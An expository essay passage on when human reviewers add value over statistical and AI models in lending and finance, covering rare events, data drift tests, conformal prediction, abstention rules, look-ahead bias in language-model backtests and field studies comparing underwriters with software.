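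Trading firms have less of this problem. As *Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling* (2026) notes, a firm that turns down a trade can follow the market afterwards and estimate what the trade would have earned. The estimate is rough because the firm's own order would have moved the price.

### Rare events

Some events are so rare that even a complete record contains few of them or none. Suppose a bank has 160 quarters of data, or 40 years, without a banking crisis. If the quarters are independent and the probability of a crisis in each is *p*, the chance of seeing none is (1 − *p*)^160. Setting this equal to 5% gives

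*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/160) ≈ 1.9%.

If a bank's data covers 40 years without a crisis, the 95% upper bound on the chance of a crisis is about 1.9% a quarter. The data is therefore compatible with a crisis every 13 or 14 years on average. To bring the bound down to 0.1% a quarter, the bank would need about 750 years of data without a crisis.

Data on more loans would not help, because a bank with ten million borrowers still has records from only 160 quarters, and the same economy affected all the borrowers in each quarter. Quarters are also not independent, since calm ones tend to follow each other. The record therefore contains less evidence than the formula assumes, and the true bound is higher.

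Before 2008, ratings of mortgage securities depended heavily on the likelihood of an event of this kind, in which many mortgages default together. Banks pooled thousands of mortgages and sold claims on each pool in layers. Investors in the top layer lost money only after losses had used up all the layers below it. Rating agencies commonly gave the top layer AAA, their highest grade, which it deserved only if the mortgages were very unlikely to default together.

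A pool of 100 mortgages, each with a 5% chance of default, might have a top layer that loses money only if more than 20 default. If the defaults are independent, the chance of such a loss is about one in 50 million. But if there is a one-in-ten chance of a housing slump, and 32% of the mortgages default in a slump and 2% otherwise, the top layer loses money about one time in ten, even though each mortgage still has a 5% chance of default. Data from years without a slump contain no direct evidence of how likely a slump is or how many borrowers would default in one.

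The AAA rating did not show how much data it was based on. In an essay for the Systemic Risk Centre (2025), Hsu recalls that markets and regulators for a time treated everything rated AAA as equally safe. Rating agencies had decades of default records for the company bonds in this category, but very few for the securities assembled from the riskier layers of other securities.

It would be natural to conclude that the models failed because they contained no fall in house prices. Gerardi, Lehnert and colleagues (2008), in *Making Sense of the Subprime Crisis*, tested this by putting themselves in the position of an analyst in 2005. They split the growth in foreclosures into two parts:

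d*f*/d*t* = d*f*/d*p* × d*p*/d*t*

Here *f* stands for foreclosures, *p* for house prices and *t* for time. d*f*/d*p* measures how strongly foreclosures respond to prices, and d*p*/d*t* is how prices change over time. Lenders had made almost all subprime mortgages (loans to borrowers with weak credit) while house prices were rising. Even so, standard default models that used only data up to 2004 gave a rough but usable estimate of how a fall in prices would affect foreclosures.

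Better data also existed in a set of records that followed Massachusetts homeowners from the late 1980s, through a period of falling prices. As far as the researchers could tell, the industry made little use of them. The records also avoided a flaw in the usual loan-by-loan data, which counted a struggling borrower who refinanced twice and then lost the house as two successes and one default rather than one lost home.

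The models extrapolated better than the argument implies, and the larger mistake was about where house prices would go. In 2005, analysts at a large investment bank estimated that a typical pool of subprime mortgages would lose 17% in a "meltdown", in which house prices fell 5% over the life of the deal. By late 2008, market prices implied a loss of 18.3%. But the analysts had given the meltdown only a 5% probability. One crash cannot prove that this probability was too low, but a few years of rising prices could not have justified it either.

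People chose that 5%. Gunter Löffler of the University of Ulm goes further and blames the surprise on risk managers who failed to apply the tools they had, or on senior managers who overruled them, rather than on traditional risk models. If he is right, more human discretion would have done little to help the banks that were taken by surprise.

### Changed conditions

Plentiful data can go out of date. Let *x* stand for the facts about a case and *y* for its outcome. The training data come from a joint distribution, which has two parts:

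P(*x*, *y*) = P(*x*) P(*y*|*x*)

P(*x*) describes which cases arrive, and P(*y*|*x*) describes how likely each outcome is, given the facts of a case. P(*x*) changes when the lender in the earlier example switches from lending to salaried staff to lending to freelancers. P(*y*|*x*) changes if freelancers with the same income and debts become more likely to default.

Staff can notice a change in the mix of applications, P(*x*), as soon as the new ones arrive, and statistical methods can help detect unusual cases. If the chance that a given applicant will repay, P(*y*|*x*), changes, the applications may look the same as before. The lender discovers the change only when borrowers stop paying, perhaps a year or two later.

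The oil price of April 2020 was an extreme change in P(*x*), the distribution of a model's inputs. On 20 April, the main US oil contract for delivery in May fell from about $18 a barrel to settle at minus $37.63. Anyone who held the contract to expiry had to take delivery of oil at Cushing, Oklahoma, where the pandemic had left almost no free storage, so holders paid others to take the contract. The contract had never traded below zero since its launch in 1983. Many models for pricing options could not handle a negative price because they use the logarithm of the price, and a negative number has no real logarithm. Some brokers' software could not process negative prices either.

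Those who saw the danger knew about the storage tanks and the delivery terms; they did not have a longer price history. The exchange operator, CME Group, had told its members earlier that month that its systems could handle negative prices, and it had another pricing formula ready. This is good evidence for human judgement, but mostly for the judgement of people who set up systems in advance. On the day, the price went from zero to its settlement level in under half an hour, leaving traders little time to work out what was happening.

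Pandemic payment holidays changed how likely a borrower with a given credit file was to repay, or P(*y*|*x*). In the spring of 2020, lenders let millions of borrowers pause their payments. Under US emergency law, a lender that agreed to a pause generally had to keep reporting the account as up to date if it had been up to date before. A clean credit file, which had previously meant that a borrower was paying, could now also mean that the lender had agreed to a pause. Average US credit scores rose that year, even though unemployment had reached its highest level since the Great Depression.

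Suppose 2% of borrowers with clean files used to default. If a tenth of clean files now belong to people on a payment holiday, and 15% of those people will default, the default rate for clean files becomes 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 15% = 3.3%. A model built in 2019 would still predict 2%.

In this case, a loan officer could ask the applicant whether she had paused any payments. The lender could also add the question to its application form, which would give the software the answer too. Much of what staff learn by asking can be recorded as data in this way. But for the first year or so, the lender will have no past cases that include the new answer, so a person will have to decide how much weight to give it.

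Sometimes models and human experts both overlook the fact that matters. Hsu points out that before Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, banks and supervisors sorted deposits into categories such as retail and wholesale, or interest-bearing and non-interest-bearing. When customers lost confidence in the bank, the uninsured depositors rushed to withdraw their money. The categories no longer reflected who held the deposits, and experienced supervisors used the same categories as the models.

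### Behaviour that responds to the model

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that a relationship in past data can break down once a government bases policy on it, a point now known as the Lucas critique. Economists had noticed that unemployment tended to be lower when inflation was higher. But if a government deliberately raises inflation to create jobs, workers come to expect higher prices and ask for higher wages, and the relationship weakens. The critique applies to a lender too, because the probability of an outcome given an applicant's details, P(*y*|*x*), in its records depends on the rules that were in force when people made their choices.

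Credit scores give applicants a reason to change the data used to score them without changing how likely they are to repay. In the United States, a parent can add a child as an authorised user of a credit card, and the card's history then usually appears on the child's credit file. Companies began selling strangers authorised-user status on accounts with good payment histories, which raised the buyers' scores without making them any better able to repay.

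Other people's choices can also make a model's errors one-sided. Zillow Offers, a business of the US property website Zillow, used software to estimate what a house would sell for and made the owner a cash offer. Owners know things that are missing from the data, such as whether the cellar floods. Suppose the software values two houses at $300,000 each and Zillow offers that amount, when one is worth $280,000 and the other $320,000. The estimates are right on average, but only the owner of the worse house accepts, so the company overpays by $20,000 for the house it buys. A test on past sales would not reveal this problem, because those sellers were not responding to Zillow's offers.

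Zillow announced in November 2021 that it would close its house-buying business, after writing down the value of its houses by $304 million in one quarter. House prices had surged that year before their growth slowed, and Rich Barton, the chief executive, blamed the difficulty of forecasting them. Opendoor, a rival that bought houses in a similar way, stayed in business. Changed market conditions and sellers' choices probably both contributed to Zillow's losses, but it is unclear how much was due to each. An inspector can find a damp cellar but has no special knowledge of what houses will sell for in six months.

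Danielsson and Uthemann (2025) argue in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises* that an AI system cannot learn what is missing from its data, which in a crisis includes how other firms and the authorities will react. There are few past crises to learn from, and a central bank may not know how it will respond until one happens. An AI system may therefore perform well for years and win its users' trust, then fail when mistakes are most expensive, a pattern Danielsson and Uthemann call wrong-way risk.

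Shared models add to the danger. In a panic, a firm does better to sell if others are selling and to hold if others are holding, so its best choice depends on what it expects them to do. Firms whose models come from the same data or the same supplier are more likely to make the same choice at once. Danielsson and Uthemann say AI could also stabilise the system, depending on how severe the shock is and what objectives people have given the AI. But they expect future crises to be more intense than past ones because AI responds so quickly.

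A person is most useful here before anything happens, when she can ask what the firm would do if its competitors had bought the same model. She may also know from talking to other traders that many of them hold the same position, information that the firm's own data would not contain.

### People have limited experience too

The first reply to the argument is that human experience is also a set of past cases, and usually a much smaller one. An analyst who has worked for 30 years without a crisis has seen 120 quarters. By the same formula, her experience rules out only crisis rates above about 2.5% a quarter, so she has less evidence than a model with 40 years of data. She also doesn't know whether the applicants she refused would have repaid.

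The housing boom supports this reply. Foote, Gerardi and Willen argue that borrowers and investors made logical decisions given their beliefs about house prices, which later proved far too optimistic. In their view, the structure of the mortgage market and financial innovation explain those beliefs no better than they explain the Dutch tulip bubble of the 1630s. Professional investors had read about earlier bubbles, but that did not protect them from this one.

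People can reason from causes as well as from past cases. Someone who has never seen a negative oil price can still work out that a buyer with nowhere to put the oil will pay to be rid of it. This gives people an advantage over a model that has only price data. But the mortgage investors of 2005 also reasoned about causes, and most of them got it wrong. The difference may be that people in the oil market knew a specific fact, that the tanks were nearly full, while the mortgage investors had a general view about where house prices were heading. Two cases are too few to establish this, but they are a reason to ask what a reviewer knows before relying on her experience.

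### Firms can test models on invented scenarios

A firm can test how its model would behave in a crisis before one happens by feeding in falling house prices, mass unemployment or a closed port. The investment bank's 17% estimate came from an exercise like this and was close to the loss that markets later expected. A risk manager who entered a negative price into an oil-option model in 2019 would have found the problem within a minute.

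Thinking of possible scenarios was the hard part, but general AI models can now help by listing hundreds of ways a market might break down. Managers still have to judge which scenarios are plausible and how much to spend preparing for them. The mortgage analysts, for example, had the right scenario in their report but gave it little weight.

Invented scenarios work less well when other people's reactions are the main unknown. In an exercise that ended in 2024, the Bank of England tried to address this by asking about 50 banks, insurers, funds and other firms how they would respond to a sudden market shock. The answers showed that some firms were counting on loans that the banks did not intend to make, which no single firm's data would have revealed.

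When outcomes are missing, a scenario can show how much a result depends on an assumption, but not which assumption is true. Mansouri hid some of the known outcomes of real loans and then compared pairs of models. An analysis that treated the hidden loans as similar to the visible ones ranked all 120 pairs and got 16 wrong. At the stricter of two settings, an analysis that allowed the odds of default to differ by a factor of three ranked 37 of 60 pairs, all correctly, and left the other 23 undecided. It avoided errors by not ranking pairs that the data could not settle, an improvement that came from a better method rather than a person's opinion of each loan.

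### General models draw on far wider data

The third, newer reply is that large language models learn from far more than a conventional credit model, which draws on one lender's files. Their training text is enormous and includes accounts of the crash of 1929, Japan's property bust and the negative electricity prices that Europe had seen for years before 2020. A language model may therefore draw on more financial history than anyone in the bank knows. It can also follow a causal argument about storage tanks, so people mostly lose the advantage they have over a model trained only on prices.

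This reply greatly weakens the case for human judgement in rare events and changed conditions, at least where the relevant knowledge is public. However, a bank cannot easily test whether such a model would have foreseen the 2008 financial crisis, because the model's training data include accounts of it. Reading about more crises also does not give anyone a precise probability for the next one, because there have been too few.

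Broader training data still leave gaps. There is no record of how a refused applicant would have repaid, because the loan was never made. A general model also has no access to what a business owner tells her bank manager about a divorce, unless somebody types it in. If hundreds of firms consult the same few models, their decisions may become more alike, which is the danger that Danielsson and Uthemann describe. An earlier paper, *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* (Danielsson, Macrae and Uthemann, 2019), also lists unknown-unknowns among the ways AI could create new extreme risks, and more training data do not remove them.

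### What the person has to know

In situations the training data does not cover, a person would judge better than the model when they know something relevant to the case that the model does not, and can use it before the decision takes effect. Without such knowledge, a gap in the data is a reason for caution, but not for preferring a person's guess.

A lender's training data may contain almost no freelance translators. If one applies for €20,000 and the model estimates a 3% chance of default, that estimate has little evidence behind it. An analyst who sees only the same income and debts has little experience of translators either, and may simply distrust irregular earnings. Phoning her could give him grounds to approve the loan, if two publishers have already signed for next year's work, or to refuse it despite the model's low estimate, if her main client has just switched to machine translation.

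## Checking whether a case lies outside the data

An analyst will phone the translator only if somebody notices that her application is unusual, and an estimate of 3% does not show this. To find unusual cases, a bank can compare a whole month's applicants with the training data, examine applications one at a time, or wait to see whether borrowers repay or default. Each method misses things that another catches, so a bank would normally use several, starting with the cheapest.

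### A written statement of what the model covers

Before calculating anything, staff can write down which cases the model was trained on. The statement might read, "The model was trained on unsecured loans of €2,000 to €25,000 to salaried employees in Germany, granted from 2018 to 2023, excluding applicants below the minimum bureau score. Default means three missed payments within 12 months." Anyone at the bank can then see that a freelancer or a €40,000 loan falls outside this description, and software can refer such cases to a person automatically.

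The statement catches only the gaps that somebody thought of. Nobody in 2019 would have written "excludes borrowers on payment holidays".

### The population stability index

The next check compares the mix of recent applicants with the mix in the training data. Analysts sort both groups into bands by score and calculate the population stability index:

PSI = Σ (*a* − *e*) ln(*a*/*e*)

Here *e* is a band's share of the training data, *a* is its share of recent applicants, and ln is the natural logarithm.

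| Score band | Share in training data (*e*) | Share now (*a*) | (*a* − *e*) ln(*a*/*e*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safest | 50% | 40% | 0.022 |
| Middle | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| Riskiest | 20% | 30% | 0.041 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.063 |

*A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) gives the usual rule of thumb that a value below 0.1 means no substantial change and a value above 0.25 means a large one. An index of 0.06 would therefore count as no substantial change, even though the riskiest band has grown by half. If the three bands default at rates of 1%, 3% and 10%, the lender's expected default rate has risen from 3.4% to 4.3%.

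One alternative that du Pisanie and colleagues review is the largest relative change in any band, which here is 0.5. Managers choose the alarm level and can set it lower where a wrong score would cost more. This measure's drawback is that a handful of extra applicants in a very small band can set off the alarm.

The fixed thresholds also ignore the number of applicants. With 100 applicants in ten bands, chance alone produces an index of about 0.09 on average, but with 10,000 applicants it produces about 0.001. An index of 0.06 could therefore be noise at a small lender and a clear sign of change at a large one. With large samples, ordinary significance tests can flag changes too small for most lenders to care about. In an example from the same review, a standard test firmly rejects the hypothesis of no change when the share of men among 100,000 customers moves from 50% to 50.5%.

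The index also does not show what caused a change. If a new lender enters the market and checks everybody's credit file, each file gains an enquiry, and customers may look riskier even though nothing about them has changed. Two real changes can cancel out in the score, so analysts should calculate the index for each input as well as for the total score. The index cannot detect a change in how likely a given applicant is to repay. During the payment holidays of 2020, it would, if anything, have shown a safer population.

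### Distance and density tests for single cases

One freelancer among 10,000 applicants won't move the index. To find her, analysts can measure how far her application lies from past ones, allowing for the way facts vary together. For two facts, a common measure (the Mahalanobis distance, *d*) is

*d*² = (*z*₁² − 2*ρz*₁*z*₂ + *z*₂²) / (1 − *ρ*²)

where *z*₁ and *z*₂ are the number of standard deviations by which each fact differs from its average, and *ρ* is the correlation between the two.

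Suppose income and rent have a correlation of 0.8. An applicant whose income and rent are both 1.5 standard deviations above average has a *d*² of 2.5. If income and rent follow a bell curve, more than a quarter of past applicants lie further out. Another applicant has the same income but a rent 1.5 standard deviations below average. His *d*² is 22.5, and fewer than one past applicant in 70,000 lies further out. Neither of his figures is odd by itself, so software that checks each field separately would pass him.

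A density test instead counts how many past cases lie nearby. This matters when the training data fall into clumps. If a lender has served only students and pensioners, a 45-year-old may be close to the average age and so pass a distance test, though the lender has never had a customer like him.

Both tests depend on what the bank records. If the form doesn't ask about occupation, the translator looks exactly like an employee with the same income. But if the bank records several hundred facts, nearly everyone is unusual in some way, often one that has nothing to do with repayment. It helps to restrict the tests to the facts that most affect the score.

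### Calibration checks

A calibration check compares predictions with what happened. If a lender takes on 100 customers with an average predicted default rate of 5%, about five should default within the year. Of the checks so far, only this one can reveal a change in how likely a given applicant is to repay, but the lender has to wait a year for the result and learns nothing about the people it refused.

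The check is weak when the numbers are small. Even if the model is right, nine or more of the 100 customers will default about 6% of the time. The problem is worse for unusual groups. If a bank lends to 20 translators at a predicted rate of 3% and their true rate is 10%, there is still a one-in-eight chance that none defaults.

A good overall result can hide errors too. Suppose the model predicts a 5% default rate for everyone, but salaried staff, who are 80% of borrowers, default at 4%, and freelancers, who are the other 20%, default at 9%. The overall default rate is 5%, which matches the prediction, so analysts find the error only if they check freelancers separately.

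### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives each case a set of plausible outcomes, based on the model's past errors. In the most common version, analysts hold back some past cases when building the model, then record how wrong the model was on each. Suppose a mortgage bank holds back 999 house sales and ranks the errors in the model's valuations from smallest to largest. For 90% coverage, it takes the 900th error, say €40,000. A house that the model values at €300,000 then gets a range of €260,000 to €340,000.

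The reasoning is simple. If the new house is like the old ones, its error is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 900 smallest. In general, if the bank accepts a miss rate of *α*,

P(true outcome lies in the set) ≥ 1 − *α*.

This holds for any model, even a bad one, which gets wide ranges. But it depends on exchangeability, the assumption that the new case could just as well have been one of the old ones.

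If prices fall and the model's valuations become €45,000 too high on average, the range will contain the true price only about 42% of the time, assuming the model's errors follow a bell curve. The range will still be €80,000 wide, so the analyst will see no warning. The guarantee therefore fails in a market break, when the bank most needs it.

Tests on real data have found failures of this kind. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) set a 90% coverage target for five models of kidney disease. Four met it on cases from the original source, but coverage fell to between 21% and 25% on a demonstration set of hospital records from elsewhere. In credit, *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) used real borrower data to simulate applicants who changed their details to suit the model. The more they did so, the further coverage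 fell below 90%. Retraining the model and remeasuring its errors on the new applicants largely restored coverage.

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, reduce the damage by giving some past cases, such as recent ones, more weight. This suits gradual drift better than a sudden break, after which there are no recent cases to use. *Rolling Conformal Prediction in Sequential Model Training* (2026) proves a floor for a related method:

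coverage ≥ 1 − 2*α* − 2*D*

*D* is the average distance between the distributions of the old cases and the new one, on a scale from 0 to 1. With *α* at 5%, coverage is guaranteed to be at least 90% if nothing has changed and at least 70% if *D* is 0.1. Actual coverage may be well above these minimums, but the bank can't calculate it without knowing how much the world has changed, which is what it was trying to find out.

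The guarantee is also only an average. If 4% of borrowers default, a set containing only "repays" will be right for 96% of them, which exceeds a 90% target even though the set never includes "defaults". Analysts can avoid this by measuring errors separately for past defaulters and past repayers. The same problem arises with groups of customers. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) points out that coverage can be too high for some combinations of facts and too low for others.

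### When the model should abstain

A check is only useful if an alarm changes what happens to the case. One option is for the software to abstain, that is, to make no decision and refer the case. The classic rule, published by the engineer C. K. Chow in 1970, is to abstain when the expected cost of an error exceeds the cost of abstaining. Reviewers make errors too, and *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) includes their error rate in its break-even thresholds. In the simplest case, the bank should refer a case if

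*p* > *c*/*L* + *h*

where *p* is the chance that the model is wrong, *c* the cost of a review, *L* the loss from an error and *h* the chance that the reviewer is wrong. With a $150 review, a $30,000 loss and a reviewer who errs in 2% of such cases, the threshold is 2.5%. If the reviewer errs in 10%, it rises to 10.5%.

The weak point is *p*, which usually comes from the model itself. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) separates ambiguity rejection, for cases where errors are likely, from novelty rejection, for cases unlike the training data. An applicant with a 50% chance of default is ambiguous even if the bank has seen thousands like him, while the translator is novel even though her score is only 3%. A traffic-light model that refers only middling scores will give her a green light, so the bank also needs a distance or density test.

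Banks can also decide which applications to refer by setting a limit on analysts' workload or on errors. A bank with enough analysts to review 10% of applications can refer the most doubtful 10%. Alternatively, it can cap the error rate of automated decisions at, say, 1% and automate as many as the cap allows. The first method keeps the workload steady, but in a recession the number of doubtful cases may double while the number referred stays the same. The error cap would send more cases to review, so the bank would have to find more analysts. A newer method, learning to defer, trains software to predict whether the model or the reviewer would do better on each case. It needs records of reviewers handling similar cases, which are scarcest for novel cases.

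Abstention disadvantages the applicants who are referred to a human. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) argues that applicants from under-represented groups get uncertain predictions more often, so a bank that abstains sends them disproportionately to unaided human decisions while others get a fast and consistent answer. Abstaining also discards whatever information the uncertain prediction contained. A bank can at least count how many applicants it refers from each group, and collect more data on the groups it refers most often.

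### Language models that have seen the outcome

Large language models pose the reverse problem, because a case used to test them may lie inside their training data along with its outcome, as the 2008 crisis does. Traders usually test a strategy on past markets (a backtest), giving it only the information available on each date. This doesn't stop a language model from using what it learned in training about later events. Researchers call the resulting distortion look-ahead bias.

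In *The Memorization Problem*, Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether US economic growth would exceed 2.5% in particular quarters, and told it to ignore everything after 2010. It was right for 97.6% of quarters before 2010 and 98.0% of those afterwards. For quarters after its training data ended in October 2023, it was right 40% of the time, although there were only a few of these. Hiding names did not help much either, as GPT-4o identified the company in every anonymised earnings call from Apple, Meta and Microsoft. The paper also proves that once a model has seen an outcome, a correct answer about it cannot show whether it came from skill or memory.

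Analysts can still test whether a model remembers the outcome it is asked to predict. In *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025) gave Meta's Llama 3.3 only a company's name, its ticker and a date, and asked whether the share price had risen or fallen, with "unknown" as a third option. For Kodak on 29 July 2020, when news of a government loan sent the shares up by as much as 318%, the model gave "up" a probability of about 99.99%. Gao and colleagues then had it judge 91,357 headlines from 2012 to 2023. Its judgements predicted the next day's returns, and a one-standard-deviation increase in recall strengthened this effect by about a third. For 2024, after the training data ended, recall was essentially zero and the link between recall and predictive strength disappeared.

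The bias inflates some results much more than others. In *Profit Mirage*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025) ran five trading agents built on GPT-4o in two half-year periods, one before the end of the model's training data and one after. The market rose 13% to 14% in both periods, but the agents' total returns were 50% to 72% lower in the later one. Because the test covered only two periods, other differences between 2021 and 2024 may explain some of that gap.

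Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) used a cleaner design in *DatedGPT*. They trained twelve small models from scratch, each on text up to a different year from 2013 to 2024, and had them judge 61,290 headlines. Models that could not have seen the outcomes achieved a Sharpe ratio (return relative to its volatility) of 3.20, compared with 3.65 for the model that could, so most of the apparent skill did not depend on having seen the outcomes. An earlier study with a similar design, *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (2025), also found only a modest bias in predicting returns from news.

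Training a model on data from after the forecast date can even make its forecasts worse. *Does Training on Future Data Pay?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied models trained on numerical returns instead of text. Those trained on such data from the US were less accurate in 18 of 20 US comparisons, perhaps because patterns from later years fit earlier markets poorly. Models trained on worldwide data gave more mixed results.

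A benchmark from November 2026 found that a model could recall past share movements, but found no sign that such recall improved trading returns. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, asked GPT-5.6 Luna how individual shares had moved over 20-day periods in 2022, without giving it any data. Its answers had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the real movements. For periods after its training data ended, the correlation was 0.25, which could be chance. In 91 runs of six models, covering markets in 2020, 2022 and 2026, no run had a significant return beyond what its exposure to the market and to investment styles explained. Runs that showed the companies' names did no better on this measure than runs that hid them.

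The results of these studies vary too much for a bank to correct a backtest by subtracting a standard percentage from the result. Live forecasts are safer evidence. *ChatMacro* (Alam, Boyle and colleagues, 2026) found that ChatGPT's simulated past forecasts of US inflation matched existing benchmarks, but its real-time forecasts were largely inaccurate and out of date.

Careless dating can let later information into a test even when the model has memorised nothing. Wang tested a simple rule that bought shares after good company news and sold them short after bad news. The rule earned 0.32% a trade when he matched headlines to prices by calendar date, but lost 0.07% when he let it trade only after each headline came out. Many of the headlines had appeared after the market closed, so the first test used news that had not yet come out. Official statistics can also let in later information. Crane,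 Karra and Soto (2025), in *Total Recall?*, found that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5 mixed the first published figures for economic growth with later revisions, which no forecaster had at the time.

A bank can test only on dates after the training data end, but *From Knowing to Doing* (2026) notes that this window shrinks with every new model, and short tests are noisy. In Wang's benchmark, two runs of the same model that differed only in their random seed ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average. Models trained only on text from before a given date avoid the problem, and *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026) describes some with up to 4 billion parameters, but these are far weaker than the models a bank would want to use. The remaining option is to run the system on live markets without real money for as long as the bank can wait. Consumer lenders face less risk that a model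 has already seen the outcomes, because a private borrower's repayments are unlikely to be in any training text. Old loans to listed companies are riskier test cases because they may include bankruptcies that were front-page news, which a language model could have seen in training.

### The US guidance of April 2026

On 17 April 2026 the three main US bank regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, treats validation as a test of whether a model performs as expected, generally done before its first use. Validation includes checking conceptual soundness, which covers the design, assumptions and choice of data, and outcomes analysis, which compares the model's outputs with what happened. Where a model relies heavily on expert judgement, the guidance recommends outcomes analysis for that judgement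 too.

For as long as the bank uses the model, staff monitor changes in products, clients, markets and the relevance of the data. They may adjust or rebuild a model that no longer performs as expected. If a bank wants to use a model beyond its original purpose, such as scoring freelancers with a model built for employees, the guidance suggests further analysis and reviewing the existing controls. The guidance does not prescribe a test or alarm level, so a bank that relies on a stability index of 0.1 has chosen that threshold itself.

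The guidance is most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they can still act on unsafe practices that result from poor management of model risk. The OCC issued the same text to national banks in *Model Risk Management* (2026), Bulletin 2026-13, and withdrew its 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models.

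Both documents exclude generative and agentic AI, which they call "novel and rapidly evolving", but still cover other machine-learning models. For the excluded systems, the guidance refers banks to their own risk management, and the regulators said they would ask for public comment on AI. The OCC's November framework has since given its examiners some direction. A bank that applies the April guidance unchanged to a language model should be careful with outcomes analysis, which can include backtesting, because the model's training data may already contain the outcomes.

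## Finding out whether a person improves the decision

The checks above can show a bank where its model is likely to be wrong, but not whether a reviewer would do better there. Researchers have tested this, mostly in lending, by comparing the decisions of people, models and the two together. Their results conflict. Software did better than people in a very large experiment with car loans, but in several other studies people improved on the software's recommendations.

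### A car lender that automated its underwriting

In 2013 one of the ten largest US car lenders introduced software that could approve and price a loan without an underwriter, the employee who normally does this. The lender kept its underwriters and randomly assigned each application, with equal odds, to the software or to an underwriter. The two groups of applicants therefore differed only by chance. Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2025), in *Rise of the Machines*, found that the software's loans earned 10.2% more profit and had a 6.8% lower default rate than the underwriters' loans.

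Those are relative differences. In slides from 2021, Jansen and colleagues reported the absolute figures, based on about 2 million applications and 140,000 loans. The underwriters' loans earned a 26.4% profit, and the software's earned 2.7 percentage points more. The software's loans had a default rate 1.6 points lower, even though they charged 0.44 points more interest.

*Rise of the Machines* found that people and software did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans, but people did worse on difficult ones. Among borrowers with both a low credit score and high debt relative to income, the software's profit advantage was 4.2 points, compared with 1.8 points for everyone else. This casts doubt on the common view that firms should automate the easy cases and give the hard ones to people.

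Part of the gap came from the underwriters' incentives. The lender required special approval and a higher interest rate when a high-risk borrower wanted a loan of more than 125% of the car's value. Lenders compete for car loans, so an underwriter who wanted to win could offer a risky borrower a good rate on a loan just under the limit. The underwriters' loans just under 125% went to riskier borrowers at lower rates than the software would have charged. On those loans, the software's profit advantage rose to 7.5 points.

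Random assignment and a large sample make this the best evidence that discretion can do harm. But the profit figures are averages per loan made, so they leave out any loans a lender loses to competitors by charging more. Also, no underwriter saw the software's recommendation before deciding, so the experiment cannot show what a person might have added to it.

### A slider for trade credit

A supplier that lets a business customer pay a month after delivery is also a lender. *Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019) studied 428 such lenders, with nearly 500,000 customers. All of them bought credit scores and recommended credit limits from Credit2B, which produced the scores with a neural network. At the end of November 2018, Credit2B gave a randomly chosen half of the lenders an on-screen slider that let them raise or lower a customer's recommended limit if they had information that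 was missing from the model.

Lenders with the slider made many small cuts and fewer, larger increases, and did not lend more in total. Over the next two months, they had a 13% larger reduction in late payment than the other lenders. Nearly all of the gain came from private companies without a social media account. The researchers detected no difference for listed companies or for private ones with a page on Facebook, Twitter or LinkedIn. The lenders' notes suggest what they knew about the obscure companies. For example, one lender had recorded that a customer promised to pay eventually, out of gratitude for generous terms at the start.

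Where several suppliers competed for the same customer, the slider made late payment worse. But lenders with the slider also had a 68% larger increase in orders, so some may have accepted slower payment to win sales. A model built only to predict late payment would count that choice as an error.

The experiment lasted two months, which is short even for debts that customers settle within weeks. The researchers had not registered in advance which groups of customers they would compare, which makes chance findings more likely. One of the researchers also sat on Credit2B's advisory board. The lenders without the slider still had some freedom to depart from the recommendations, so the experiment compares more discretion with less.

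### A Chinese lender that brought people back

*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studies a small-business lender in Zhejiang, China. Loan officers made its lending decisions from 2016 to 2020, and an AI system made them alone from 2021 to mid-2023. The company then brought people back to work with the AI, for two reasons. Regulators had capped its interest rates at 24%, so the AI could no longer make up for high risk by charging more. Competition was also pushing the company to lend to a wider range of businesses, for which soft information probably mattered more.

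The AI now uses more than 20,000 variables to recommend whether to lend, how much, at what rate and for how long. A randomly assigned officer then spends about half an hour in an online meeting with the applicant and the employee who prepared the application, and makes the final decision. The three periods are not an experiment, because the rate cap, the customers and the officers had all changed by the third. So the researchers estimated what each of 18,490 loans that 24 officers approved in 2024 would have earned on the AI's terms.

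The officers lent more than the AI recommended (161,846 yuan on average, compared with 126,947), for longer and at lower rates. The AI had recommended refusing 61% of these loans. The researchers estimate that the average loan earned 13,153 yuan and would have earned 12,109 on the AI's terms. The officers' contribution averaged only 0.209% of the money lent, and they reduced the profit on about 43% of the loans. These figures do not deduct the officers' pay.

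The average matters less than the variation around it. The researchers sorted the loans by what the officers had written in their notes and by the circumstances of each decision, and compared each group with all other loans:

| Circumstance | Share of loans | Difference in the officer's contribution (percentage points of the amount lent) |
|---|---|---|
| Note mentions family members willing to help | 12.7% | +0.46 |
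| Note explains a lawsuit or odd cash flows | 15.0% | +0.44 |
| Long note | 25.3% | +0.37 |
| Existing client or acquaintance referred the borrower | 34.3% | +0.22 |
| Note discusses the prospects of the business | 14.1% | +0.22 |
| Approved at the busiest hours of the day | 25.6% | −0.23 |
| Approved just before or after a holiday | 5.0% | −0.38 |
| Officer asked for documents the AI had already processed | 17.6% | −0.48 |
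| Application came from a remote area that officers rarely visit | 12.6% | −0.60 |
| Officer had approved fewer loans that day than was usual | 41.1% | −0.70 |
| Officer and borrower came from the same province | 5.0% | −1.00 |
| Borrower had loans from other lenders | 38.3% | −1.47 |

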